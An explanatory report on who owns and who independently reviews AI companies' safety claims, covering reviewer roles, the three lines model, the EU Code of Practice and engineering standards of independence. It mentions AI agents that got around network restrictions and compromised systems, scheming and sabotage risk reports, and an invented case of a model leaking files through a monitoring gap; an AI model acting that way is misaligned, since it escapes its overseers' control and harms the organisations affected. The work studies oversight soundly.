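# Independent review of AI safety claims: who owns a claim and who checks it

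## What is a safety claim, and which roles surround it?

In an independent review of AI safety claims, someone other than the AI company tests what the company says about the danger of its own systems. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test their models for dangerous abilities before release, write up what they find, and usually conclude that the remaining risk is acceptable. Few people outside the company can see the evidence for that conclusion. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US government agency NTIA, holds those who release AI systems responsible for proving that the systems perform as claimed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that a company's own proof is not enough. It notes that AI systems face less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains, and that firms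 "checking their own homework" have a poor record in other industries.

Someone has to take responsibility for a safety claim, and someone else has to test it. Neither can start until the claim is stated so that evidence could refute it.

### What makes a claim checkable

A safety claim is a true-or-false statement about the risk from a particular system in a particular use. "Our model is safe" does not qualify, because no test result could show it to be wrong. A checkable claim specifies the system, the use, the harm, a threshold for how much of that harm is acceptable, and the period for which the claim holds. The threshold comes from older engineering practice. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) write in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that assurance requires a justified claim that the failure rate will stay below some bound, such as one failure in a million demands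 on the system. They treat risk as the severity of a harm multiplied by its frequency, so an engineer who assumes the severity is fixed can limit the risk by limiting the frequency.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that reviewers obtain much the same list, and also the decision the claim is meant to support. The safety case did not define "severe harm", and the company, which had defined the term elsewhere, left it to society to judge which harms are severe. The review team therefore adopted its own definition.

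Some published claims come close to this standard. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) considered whether the company's models might act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, and put the risk at "very low, but not fully negligible". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, says in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the claim covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, in use inside and outside the company, and extends to later models within a stated scope. The threshold is the weak part, because two careful people could agree on every fact and still differ on what counts as very low.

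A loosely worded sentence can also be read as two different claims. In early 2026 Anthropic's policy set a threshold at AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". After readers pointed out an ambiguity, Anthropic (2026) conceded that the phrase could mean doubling either the rate of progress in AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers. It then rewrote the text to specify the rate of progress. Doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress, so a company could have crossed the threshold on one reading but not on the other.

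Here is an invented claim about an invented model: "this model cannot complete a week-long research project unaided." Whether it is true depends almost entirely on what counts as a research project. In November 2026 METR updated its measurements of how long a task AI models can finish, rating each task by the time a person needs for it. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the strongest models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Yet when METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). For the best current models, then, the invented claim is doubtful if a research project means a well-defined job with a checkable answer, but it may still hold if a project means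 finding a question worth asking and a sound way to answer it.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". In February 2026 Anthropic admitted that confidently ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for AI research was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

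A checkable version of the invented claim might be: "Model M, working in the company's research department with the company's standard software and no human help, completes fewer than one in twenty open-ended research projects that would take an experienced researcher forty hours. It therefore cannot speed up the company's AI research beyond what staff can supervise. This claim holds for six months, or until the company retrains the model or gives it new tools." The second sentence identifies the harm; without it, the claim would describe an ability without explaining why it matters. The last sentence sets out when the claim expires. Brundage and colleagues want every audit finding to carry such conditions and to lapse automatically once they no longer hold, because a change to the software around a model can make a correct finding misleading within days.

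### Claim, argument and evidence

The claim rests on evidence, such as test results, usage records and staff surveys. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Suppose that Model M failed all twenty research projects the company set it. To support the claim with this result, the company has to argue that the test projects resemble real ones, that the model was trying, that the testers gave it as much time and computing power as staff would, and that twenty projects are enough. Each of these steps is open to a defeater, which is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument.

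If the model's true success rate is *p* and the projects are independent, the chance of twenty failures in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁰. That chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.14. So twenty failures are still compatible, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with a success rate as high as about one in seven. To lower that limit to one in twenty, the company would need fifty-nine failures in a row.

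A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, trace the method to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Offshore oil followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. Regulators were to set goals and leave operators to show how they met them, because detailed rules go out of date in a fast-moving industry. Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram, using a notation for goals and the evidence beneath them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) stresses that a safety case should run from the start of development until the system goes out of service. Habli and colleagues favour the method but concede that it can become mere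 paperwork, and that industries have adopted it because it looks sensible, without conclusive evidence that it works.

A risk report is a company's periodic written account of the risks from its models and why it judges them acceptable. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes one every three to six months. The report describes how models might cause catastrophe, the evidence of what they can do, the protections in place, the remaining risk, and whether the benefits justify that risk. It covers many models at once and, unlike a safety case, may conclude that a risk is high and that the company intends to proceed anyway. However, individual sections often amount to safety cases in prose, and a reviewer can treat them that way.

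### The six roles

The claim owner asserts the claim, must keep it true, and is accountable if it fails. For Model M, the owner might be the head of the programme that built it. If an engineer later gives the model a new tool, the owner has to find out, and then either show that the claim still holds or withdraw it.

The process owner runs the procedure that produces the evidence, here the twenty test projects. The policy owner maintains the rule on what the company must show before it uses a system. In AI companies this rule is usually part of a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does when it finds them. The invented company's framework allows staff to use a model without extra monitoring only if the model has failed at twenty week-long research projects.

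Suppose the programme is running late and asks to make do with twelve. Its own managers have a strong incentive to agree. The system safety authority is a person or body outside the project's chain of command that holds the safety requirements and can refuse waivers or approval without asking those managers.

The independent reviewer tests the claim. The reviewer did not write it or produce its evidence and does not stand to gain from its acceptance, though independence comes in degrees. Finally, the decision-maker accepts the remaining risk and allows the company to use the system. This should take more than a signature, and *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) proposes exercises for decision-makers. They identify which claims they could drop without changing their decision, say how the decision would change if the system were used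 in ways the safety case does not cover, and explain what they misjudged, imagining that events have proved them wrong six months later.

The boundaries between the roles show most clearly in what each person may sign.

| Role | Signs, for Model M | Must not sign |
|---|---|---|
| Claim owner | That the model completes fewer than one in twenty such projects, and that the owner will answer for this until the claim expires | The review of that claim |
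| Process owner | That the team ran these twenty projects, on this version, under these conditions, with these results | That the model is safe |
| Policy owner | What the rule requires, and which version is in force | A private exception for one launch |
| System safety authority | That the project meets the safety requirements, or a refusal | The claim itself, which it would then have to defend |
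| Independent reviewer | Whether the evidence supports the claim, and what the reviewer could not see | Permission to use the model |
| Decision-maker | Acceptance of the remaining risk, for this use and this period | That the tests were sound |

Few organisations use these names. Bloomfield and Rushby write of "risk owners" in critical industries, who must understand a system's hazards and justify its safety to a regulator. This role covers the claim owner's work and often the decision-maker's too. BCS, the British professional body for computing, notes that no single regulatory requirement determines who inside an organisation is responsible for AI assurance, and that risk, technology, legal, compliance and audit teams often share the responsibility.

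One person may also hold several roles. Under Anthropic's policy, its Responsible Scaling Officer proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, and approves decisions to develop or deploy models. The officer is therefore both a policy owner and a decision-maker, although the board must approve the policy changes. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies on their published policies, gave half marks on risk ownership to a company with such an officer, because the policy was unclear about whether the officer owned every AI risk. In a small company, the same person can reasonably run the tests and maintain the policy. But if a claim's owner is also its reviewer, nobody independent has checked the claim. Bowman and colleagues made the separation between these two roles clear by listing four authors, two internal reviewers and an outside reviewer separately.

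### Three kinds of review

People use the word "audit" for at least three activities: checking that a company followed its own procedure, testing whether the evidence supports the company's claim, and assessing the risk from scratch. Even careful definitions leave room for confusion. Brundage and colleagues define an audit as giving assurance that stated information is accurate "and/or" that the company is meeting the applicable standards. A headline that a company has "passed an audit" could refer to either.

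Anthropic's policy separates checks of procedure from reviews of substance. About once a year, the company commissions an outside check of whether it kept its main procedural commitments. Under the policy, this check covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". In an external review of a risk report, the reviewer judges whether the report contains enough information and whether its reasoning is sound, and says where they disagree with it.

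A developer can break a testing rule without weakening its safety claim, as a list of shortcomings that Anthropic published in October 2024 illustrates. The company had finished one round of tests three days late, which broke a rule but gave no evidence about how dangerous the models were. In some tests it had also left out basic techniques for getting the best out of a model, such as letting it reason step by step or make several attempts. That omission bears directly on the safety claim because a model tested without these techniques may look weaker than it is, though the company thought the effect was probably small.

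With Model M, the procedure check can pass while the claim fails its test. The company's rule requires twenty week-long projects, the final version of the model, two people to score each result, and a report before launch. The process owner does all of this, and a compliance reviewer checks the records and correctly reports that everything is in order. An independent reviewer then finds in the test runs that the software stopped every attempt after six hours, whereas research staff let the model work for days. In eleven of the twenty runs, the model was still making progress when it was stopped. Nobody broke the rule, because it did not mention a time limit. But the failures are weak evidence of what Model M could do in a week, and even without the cut-off, twenty failures would have been too few to support the claim.

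None of this shows that Model M *can* do the research. To find that out, the reviewer would have to make an assessment, perhaps by running the projects again without the cut-off or by studying what staff have got the model to do. METR (2026) both checked the company's evidence and made its own assessment for a similar, real claim that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field was very low. Anthropic had relied in part on a survey of how people used the model. METR objected to the small sample and to the coarse questions and their framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". On the company's evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion. It still accepted the conclusion because its own tests, and the lack of any public report of the model automating a key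 field, supported it. A reader told only that METR agreed the risk was very low would get the wrong idea of how well Anthropic had made its case.

An outsider can also assess a question about a company without reviewing a company report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) asks how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers cannot follow all the evidence and reasoning behind them. Those conclusions are now METR's own claims, and someone else would need access to the same evidence to test them.

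## Who should own a safety claim?

The head of the programme that built Model M owned its safety claim, but the company could instead have chosen the engineers who trained the model, the executive who will earn a bonus if it sells, the central safety team that tested it, or the policy owner who looks after the safety framework. It could also have given the claim to a committee or paid an outside firm to vouch for it.

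The owner of a safety claim must keep it true and answer for it, so the company should ask whether a candidate for the role can change the system, knows the evidence, and would bear the consequences if the claim were false.

| Candidate | Can it change the system? | Does it know the evidence? | Does it bear the consequences? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team that built the system | Yes, though it often cannot delay a launch | Very well, for its own part | Partly, through careers and reputation |
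| Executive who profits from its use | Yes, and can stop the launch | Mostly from summaries | Yes, both gains and losses |
| Central safety team | Rarely | Well, where it ran the tests | Blame for a failure, little credit for a success |
| Policy owner | No, only the rule | Knows what the rule demands | Little |
| Committee | Sometimes, by a vote | From papers that others prepare | Thinly, because the members share them |
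| Outside firm | No | Only what the company shows it | At most a contract and some reputation |

Nobody listed in the table would bear the full consequences of a false claim about a dangerous model, because most of the harm would fall on people outside the company. The most one can ask is that the claim's owner has something serious to lose.

Knowing the evidence also means understanding what it shows. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts how AI agents in OpenAI's internal tests got around network restrictions between May and July 2026 and compromised parts of the company's own systems and those of Hugging Face, another AI company. Engineers had noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but understood what it meant only after an audit in July.

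A policy owner who also owned the safety claim could rescue a failing claim by loosening the policy it is judged against. A committee pools knowledge and is harder for one ambitious executive to pressure than a single subordinate, but after a failure each member can blame the majority. An outside firm looks independent, but it would be vouching for a system that the company may change every week without telling it. Contractors wrote most of the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft, and it missed the fire risk that destroyed one of the aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. The company would also need a second outsider to review the firm's claim.

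### The case for the risk-taker

The people who create and control a risk should own the safety claim about it. In an AI company, the owner is usually the executive in charge of the research or the product, and the builders under them own parts of the claim. A claim stays true only if somebody acts when the system changes. If an engineer wants to give Model M access to the company's email, the executive can forbid it, delay it until someone has tested it, or withdraw the claim. A safety team without authority over the project can only advise. If that team owned the claim, the executive would benefit from every shortcut while the team had to explain why it was safe.

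The obvious objection is that this executive has the strongest motive to believe the claim. Even an honest person whose bonus depends on a March launch will tend to find twenty failed test projects convincing in February, and will ask for more tests mainly when the results are bad. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) cites an analysis of past failures in finance which found that people who take risks for a firm have often had incentives to put profit ahead of reducing those risks.

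Moving the claim to a different owner does not remove the motive. The executive still controls the system but no longer has a duty to keep the claim true. The new owner also depends on the executive's staff for information, and as Schuett notes, people who monitor a business may not realise that they see only what it chooses to show them. Many industries therefore leave ownership with the risk-taker and add a separate check by someone who does not gain from the launch. But if that check is weak, the company is left with only a biased owner.

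The argument from control also weakens once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone can then keep a copy and alter it. The executive can no longer keep the claim true after release, so the claim has to hold whatever later users do to the model.

A review stays independent only while the reviewer leaves the writing to the owner. Suppose a reviewer finds "Model M cannot complete a week-long research project" too strong and drafts a replacement that adds "without access to the internet". If the owner adopts it and someone later asks whether that exception was wide enough, the reviewer has to judge their own sentence. The boundary between reviewing and writing is blurred, because anyone who makes a useful objection also suggests a better wording. The team that reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming (a model secretly pursuing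 aims of its own), for example, had to adopt its own definition of "severe harm". A workable rule is that the reviewer explains what is wrong and what evidence would settle it, and the owner writes and signs the new version. If the reviewer's words end up in the claim anyway, someone else should review that part.

### The three lines model

Large firms commonly arrange this division through the three lines model, or three lines of defence. The Institute of Internal Auditors publishes the best-known version. The first line is the managers who provide the product and manage its risks. The second line gives them expert help, and monitors and challenges how they handle risk. The third line is internal audit, which assesses everyone else's work and reports to the board. Internal audit stands outside management because non-executive directors work part-time and would otherwise know little beyond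 what the executives tell them.

Schuett describes who would hold each role in an AI company. The lowest level of ownership falls to the senior researcher who leads a project at a research lab, or the manager who leads a product's development at a big technology company. Above them, a single executive is responsible, such as the chief technology officer or the chief scientific officer. Schuett advises against splitting this responsibility between executives, because that can dilute it. A chief risk officer leads the advice and monitoring, with support from the legal and compliance team, but lawyers who have the power to decide also count as risk-takers.

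Schuett thinks companies should arguably avoid assigning risk monitoring to their technical safety, ethics and policy teams. These teams seem suited to the role, but they rarely consider themselves responsible for managing risk. The advice has become harder to follow since 2022, because safety frameworks now depend on tests that such teams often run.

In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal auditors in 166 countries, 75 percent of those who knew the model reported that their organisation followed it. But Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. There is some evidence for internal audit on its own. In a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of units that had not been audited. However, the sample was small, and managers' impressions are a poor measure of actual risk.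 Critics also fear that the model creates a false sense of security, arguing that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". Schuett takes these criticisms seriously but does not think they discredit the model as a whole. Another complaint is that internal auditors step in too late or side with management, which Schuett attributes mainly to how a company sets up and staffs its audit unit.

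### The EU's allocation of responsibilities

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has an arrangement much like the three lines model. Companies can sign the Code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code's safety chapter covers "systemic risks", roughly the large-scale dangers of the most advanced models. The chairs who drafted the chapter say in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under it.

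An online edition, Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), reproduces the final text of 10 July 2025. The wording appears to be still current, since DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which the European Commission's digital department published on 28 October 2026, interprets the same four responsibilities:

- Risk oversight means overseeing how the company assesses and reduces risk. It goes to a committee of the board, or to another independent council or board.
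- Risk ownership means managing the risks themselves and the response to serious incidents. It goes to executives who also run the activities that create the risks, such as research or product development, and they pass parts of it down to operational managers.
- Risk support and monitoring includes conducting risk assessments. It goes to at least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or product development.
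- Risk assurance means telling the board, or another independent body, whether the company's processes and measures are adequate. It goes to someone such as a head of internal audit, with outside help as appropriate.

The Code presumes that a company has met the requirement if it does all this, as appropriate for its risks. The simpler rules for smaller companies do not repeat the ban on a monitor who also runs the business.

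The Code gives ownership to the people who create the risk and adds separate checks, but it assigns responsibility for risks and processes, not for claims. Elsewhere it requires each company to report why the risks from a model are acceptable, and to update the report if there are reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this justification. This is very nearly a claim owner's duty, but it falls on the company as a whole, and the Code does not specify who must notice when the justification has been undermined. A company could name that person in its safety framework, which must already describe how it allocates responsibility.

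The monitoring role has a second weakness. The executive who monitors the company's risk assessments may also conduct them, and would then be checking evidence from their own department. Internal audit is more independent, but its task is to judge whether processes are adequate. A company can follow a process that looks adequate and still reach a conclusion that the evidence does not support, as with Model M's test projects.

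DG CNECT concentrates on how responsibilities are allocated because it considers this the part of the commitment that most needs clarifying. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) examine how internal audit could fill the assurance role. It could audit the model, the systems around it (such as access controls or monitoring), or the company's governance, such as who may override a decision not to release. Audits of the model give the most direct evidence about danger, but they are the most expensive and go out of date fastest, because people keep finding new ways around a model's safeguards. Governance audits are cheaper and stay current longer, but they give less evidence about whether any particular claim is true. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a mixed team, with a chief audit executive inside the company who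 can see the most sensitive material and outside specialists who add credibility.

Few companies had documented such arrangements by the end of 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies on their published commitments. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0 percent, and seven companies scored 0 percent for internal audit. The frameworks often left unclear who had the final say or a veto. Actual practice may be better than the published commitments. Still, a framework combining the companies' best governance commitments would have scored 75 percent on governance, against a median of 20 percent, so most companies could have improved a good deal by adopting each other's commitments.

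### Mapping who is responsible for what

Assigning four responsibilities can still leave out a task. Researchers at the University of York have developed a notation for finding such gaps in AI systems whose failure can injure people, such as self-driving cars and diagnostic software. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2023) sets out the notation's basic form, in which each entry reads "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O". The actor can be a person, an organisation or an AI system, and the occurrence is a decision, an action or an omission.

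The notation separates four senses of "responsible". Role responsibility is a duty that comes with a job. Causal responsibility means contributing to an outcome, and legal responsibility means being liable for compensation or punishment. Moral responsibility is harder to define. A later white paper by Ryan, Porter and colleagues, *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, bases it on answerability. A person is answerable for something if it is appropriate to ask them to justify it. Being answerable does not make someone blameworthy, because their justification may be good. A claim owner is answerable in this sense from the day they sign.

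*Safety engineering, role responsibility and lessons from the Uber ATG Tempe Accident* (Ryan Conmy, Porter and Habli, 2023) gives an example in which people are responsible in one of these senses but not another. Engineers train a car's vision system on a database of more than 100,000 pictures of road signs. Some of the labels are wrong, the car fails to recognise a stop sign, and there is an accident. The database's curators contributed to the accident, but they never intended anyone to use their pictures for a safety-critical purpose. One might instead blame the engineers who chose the database. By the same reasoning, a claim owner is answerable for evidence that other people produced, because the owner chose to rely on it.

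To analyse a system, the York researchers draw a diagram of the actors, their tasks and the documents that pass between them. They then check it against a list of possible failures. A responsibility may be unassigned, duplicated or never communicated to the person who has it, and a task may happen early, late or not at all. Project managers usually use a chart that lists who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed for each task. The researchers think this chart is too coarse for their analysis, as it is poorly suited to long chains of suppliers and questions of legal liability.

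Ryan Conmy and colleagues compared a standard hazard analysis with the findings of the investigation into a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, where a self-driving Uber test car hit a pedestrian. The standard analysis left out several of the roles and causes that the investigators had identified. This is suggestive, but a missing role is easier to spot once an accident report has named it. The York papers offer worked examples but no evidence that the method prevents accidents. The white paper also excludes general-purpose models like ChatGPT, though it suggests that many of the same problems may arise with them.

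One such problem is "many hands", where so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible. The York researchers also worry about the "liability sink", a person such as a doctor or driver who takes the blame for a system's outputs but did not create the system and cannot understand it well enough to prevent harm. A safety team that owned a claim about a model it could not alter would be in a similar position.

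### A name, a date, a number and a tested stop

A company can draw such a diagram without publishing it. Rosenbacke and colleagues, writing in October 2026, want companies to give public answers that outsiders can check to three sets of questions: who inside the organisation can refuse approval, and who is accountable for giving it; who outside it checks the decision, and what they can do if they disagree; and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it.

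Each answer must name a person with defined authority, not a committee or a job title. It must give the date the arrangement took or will take effect, and a number that someone else can measure. Finally, it must describe a stop that someone has exercised or has tested under independent observation, or admit that neither has happened. Rosenbacke and colleagues would rather a company admit that nobody has stopped anything so far than describe its procedures. The number they find most informative is how many decisions changed after a challenge. A company could inflate this number with trivial challenges, so an outsider would need to read some of the records behind it.

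They also want a record of each important decision, started before anyone acts on the decision. The record should show who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision, who made it, whether anyone could still undo it, and what happened afterwards. The challenger's pay and promotion must not depend on the decision going through, and the public version of the record should leave out the challenger's name, so that a junior employee can object without being punished.

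Naming one person as the owner of a claim could make them a scapegoat. Under the proposal, the name is meant to keep responsibility for a decision from being lost in a committee, without making one individual responsible for the failure of a whole institution. Later reviewers should therefore judge the decision rather than its outcome, by checking whether the decision-maker disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered warnings in writing. Otherwise companies will end up with decision-makers who avoid the hardest cases, like surgeons who keep their death rates down by refusing the sickest patients. Rosenbacke and colleagues also concede that the name on a record is "decoration" if the record can never lead to a correction or a sanction.

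They want the decision-maker to be named. The safety claim also needs its own named owner, because a decision-maker whose launch goes wrong can reasonably say they relied on what the claim owner told them.

### One claim, four owners and a gap

The invented company now lets Model M work as an agent on its research computers and expects it to carry out 100,000 tasks over the next six months. The top claim is that the chance of Model M sending a confidential file to a machine outside the company during that time is below 2 percent. The head of research owns this claim because that person decides which tools the model gets. The head of research splits the claim into four parts and gives each to someone who can change what it describes.

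| Sub-claim | Owner |
|---|---|
| Model M tries to send out a confidential file in at most one task in 10,000 | Head of training |
| The network blocks at least 99 percent of attempts to reach addresses that are not on the approved list | Head of infrastructure |
| The monitor raises an alarm for at least 90 percent of transfers to unapproved addresses that get past the block | Head of monitoring |
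| Staff cut the connection in time after at least 95 percent of alarms | Head of security |

At these limits, 100,000 tasks produce ten attempts on average, and the network lets through an average of 0.1 attempts. The monitor misses a tenth of those, which gives 0.01 leaks. The other 0.09 set off an alarm, but staff react too slowly to 5 percent of alarms, which adds 0.0045 leaks. The expected number of leaks is therefore 0.0145. The chance of at least one leak cannot exceed that, so the top claim holds by a small margin.

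In the first week, the team that maintains the research tools adds a code-sharing website to the approved list so that Model M can download software. The website also accepts uploads, which the network does not block because the address is approved. The monitor watches only unapproved addresses. The head of infrastructure assumes that the monitor covers approved sites too, while the head of monitoring assumes that nobody would approve a site that accepts uploads.

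All four sub-claims are still true as written. But if one attempt in five goes through the website, the company can expect about two leaks in six months. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one leak is about 87 percent. Even if only one attempt in a hundred goes through the website, that chance is about 11 percent, more than five times the limit.

Schuett describes this kind of gap, in which two teams each believe the other has a risk covered. Rosenbacke and colleagues admire the practice of polling every station before a rocket launch, where a single "no-go" holds the rocket. Polling the four owners in this way would not reveal the gap, because each would truthfully answer "go".

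The safety claim also needs a fifth sub-claim, that no route out of the network escapes both the block and the monitor. It belongs to the head of research, because it concerns how the parts fit together and none of the other four owners can keep it true alone. The head of research can then require the tools team to report any new address before adding it to the list. To test the arrangement, an engineer could plant a harmless file marked as confidential, have Model M upload it to each approved site while an outsider watches, and record how many minutes pass before someone cuts the connection. The company should repeat the test whenever the list changes.

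## What makes a reviewer independent?

The outsider who watches the upload test might not work for the head of research but still have a stake in the result. An engineer from another department may need a promotion from the same executives, a consultant may hope for more work from the company, and an academic who helped design the monitor last year would be checking their own design.

Independence is easier to judge in parts. The table lists six parts for the twenty test projects behind Model M's original claim, with the records that would let someone else check each part.

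| Part | Process owner | Independent reviewer | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship | Designed or ran the tests | Wrote neither the tests nor the claim | Names on the test plan and on drafts of the claim |
| Reporting line | Often works to the programme's deadline | Has a manager who does not answer for the launch | Who writes the reviewer's appraisal |
| Money | Draws on the programme's budget | Earns the same whatever the finding | Contract, bonuses, shares, prospects of further work |
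| Access to information | Sees the full record of the tests | Decides what to ask for, and gets it | Requests that the company refused |
| Choice of method | Follows the procedure in the rule | Can change the tests or add new ones | Tests that the company did not propose |
| Right to publish or object | Passes the results to the claim owner | Can report without the claim owner's approval | Contract terms, and who receives an objection |

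A process owner can be entirely honest and still differ from the reviewer on every row. The person who ran the twenty projects followed the rule, and the reviewer's job was to ask whether the six-hour cut-off made the results worthless.

A reviewer can also be independent of one party but not of another. A central safety team may be independent of the programme that built Model M, but it still belongs to a company that needs the launch to succeed.

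Strength in one part does not make up for weakness in another. A reviewer with no financial ties and full publication rights will not find the six-hour cut-off without seeing the test runs. Access is easy to overlook because it does not appear on an organisation chart. The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019), an industry guide to checking the safety systems of hazardous plants, suggests that the project team appoint a contact person to identify likely sources of evidence and collect them for the assessor. This saves time, but even an assessor from a separate organisation may then see only what the contact person thought relevant. The guide also warns that the most serious failings tend to be in areas that nobody has addressed, and a contact person is unlikely to have evidence about those areas to pass on.

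The right to publish and the right to object can partly replace each other, but a reviewer with neither can only advise. An internal reviewer who cannot publish may still stop a launch by taking an objection to the system safety authority. An outside reviewer usually has no standing to do this, so they put pressure on the company mainly by publishing. That pressure is weaker when the company has the right to redact the review, as Anthropic did with METR's October 2026 assessment.

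### How engineering standards grade independence

Engineers defined independence long before anyone reviewed AI models. IEEE 1012, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, covers verification and validation, which means checking that a system meets its specification and suits its intended use. When people outside the project do this, engineers call it independent verification and validation (IV&V). The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describe independence as the IV&V team's freedom to work "without interference or restraint", and judge it on technical, managerial and financial dimensions.

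*Why IV&V Matters*, a publication of the US state of Georgia, turns these into conditions that someone could check:

- **Technical independence:** nobody on the IV&V team takes part in developing the system.
- **Managerial independence:** the team belongs to an organisation separate from those that develop the system and manage the programme. It can send its findings to state and federal management without the developers reviewing or approving them first.
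- **Financial independence:** an organisation independent of the developers controls the team's budget.

These conditions cover authorship, reporting line and money, and the ban on prior approval protects the reviewer's right to object. Control of the budget matters most late in a project. The National Academies want wider checks when software changes are large and deadlines critical, but note that deadlines and tight budgets can lead managers to cut IV&V instead. JDN's *Guiding Principles of IV&V*, a Malaysian government handbook based on the 2012 edition of IEEE 1012, also requires a provider to be independent, and to be seen as independent, at every stage from requirements to maintenance.

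IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, ties the distance between assessor and project to the danger. It covers electronic systems that prevent accidents, such as one that shuts down a chemical reactor when the pressure rises too high. Engineers give each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, according to how much it must reduce the risk. Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments*, a supplier's guide, reproduces the standard's minimum requirements for the assessor:

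| Level | Minimum | Preferred |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Independent person | – |
| SIL 2 | Independent person | Independent department |
| SIL 3 | Independent department | Independent organisation |
| SIL 4 | Independent organisation | – |

An "independent organisation" can be part of the same company. According to a note from the standard, reproduced in Omron's *Is There Any Correlation Between The Level Of Independence Required*, a skilled internal unit may qualify if its management and resources are separate from the main development's. Conversely, some companies may have to hire an outsider even to find an "independent person". An AI company could therefore meet the highest grade with its own staff, but only if the people who run the launch control neither the unit's managers nor its budget.

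For road vehicles, the International Organization for Standardization adapted this scheme in ISO 26262, whose second part is ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018). 42how's *EPB System Functional Safety Note (19)*, a trade article, describes its four grades of independence:

- **I0:** the check is advisable, and if the company carries it out, someone other than the author should do so.
- **I1:** someone other than the author must carry out the check.
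- **I2:** the checker must also come from a different team, with a different direct superior.
- **I3:** the checker must come from a different department or organisation, independent in management, resources and the authority to release the product.

I3 requires the reviewer to be independent of whoever has authority to release the product. A reviewer whose department also approves launches has a reason to conclude that its last approval was sound. The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, an industry association, treats compliance with ISO 26262 as necessary but not generally sufficient for a safe product.

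AI companies could borrow the principle that a claim needs a more independent reviewer if more harm would follow from its being wrong. A claim about rude answers might need only an independent person, while a claim that a model cannot help make a biological weapon would need an independent organisation. The exact grades are harder to transfer. In the university text *Functional Safety*, Lundteigen (2026) notes that the current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, does not permit AI in the systems it covers. Engineers cannot specify, inspect and predict a trained model as fully as the standard expects.

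An assessor's distance from the project is also a poor guide to how thoroughly they check it. Lundteigen describes a typical assessment in which one or two people prepare for a few days, spot-check the main documents, and spend a day or two on the visit and interviews. An assessor from an independent organisation could work this way and never re-examine a test run.

### Effective challenge in banks

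US bank regulators focused on whether a review leads to changes. Banks use statistical models to estimate, for example, how many borrowers will default, and a wrong model can lose them a lot of money. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, made "effective challenge" its guiding principle. Effective challenge is critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and bring about appropriate changes. It depends on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence.

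The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2017), another regulator's version of the same guidance, explains the three conditions. Challengers have better incentives when they are separate from the developers and the bank ties their pay to the quality of their reviews. Competence includes technical skill and knowledge of the business that uses the model. Influence comes from formal authority, standing in the organisation and support from senior managers. A bank can demonstrate this influence with cases in which a review led it to change a model or how it used one. Rosenbacke and colleagues want much the same evidence from AI companies.

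Under this guidance, independence is a way to align reviewers' incentives with the goals of the review, "not an end in itself", and banks should judge it by actions and outcomes as well as reporting lines. That is a good test of an established review team, but it is less useful for choosing a new reviewer, who has no outcomes yet. It is also less useful when a company's models are already good, because there will be few corrections to show. Reporting lines and contracts remain the best available evidence before a review begins.

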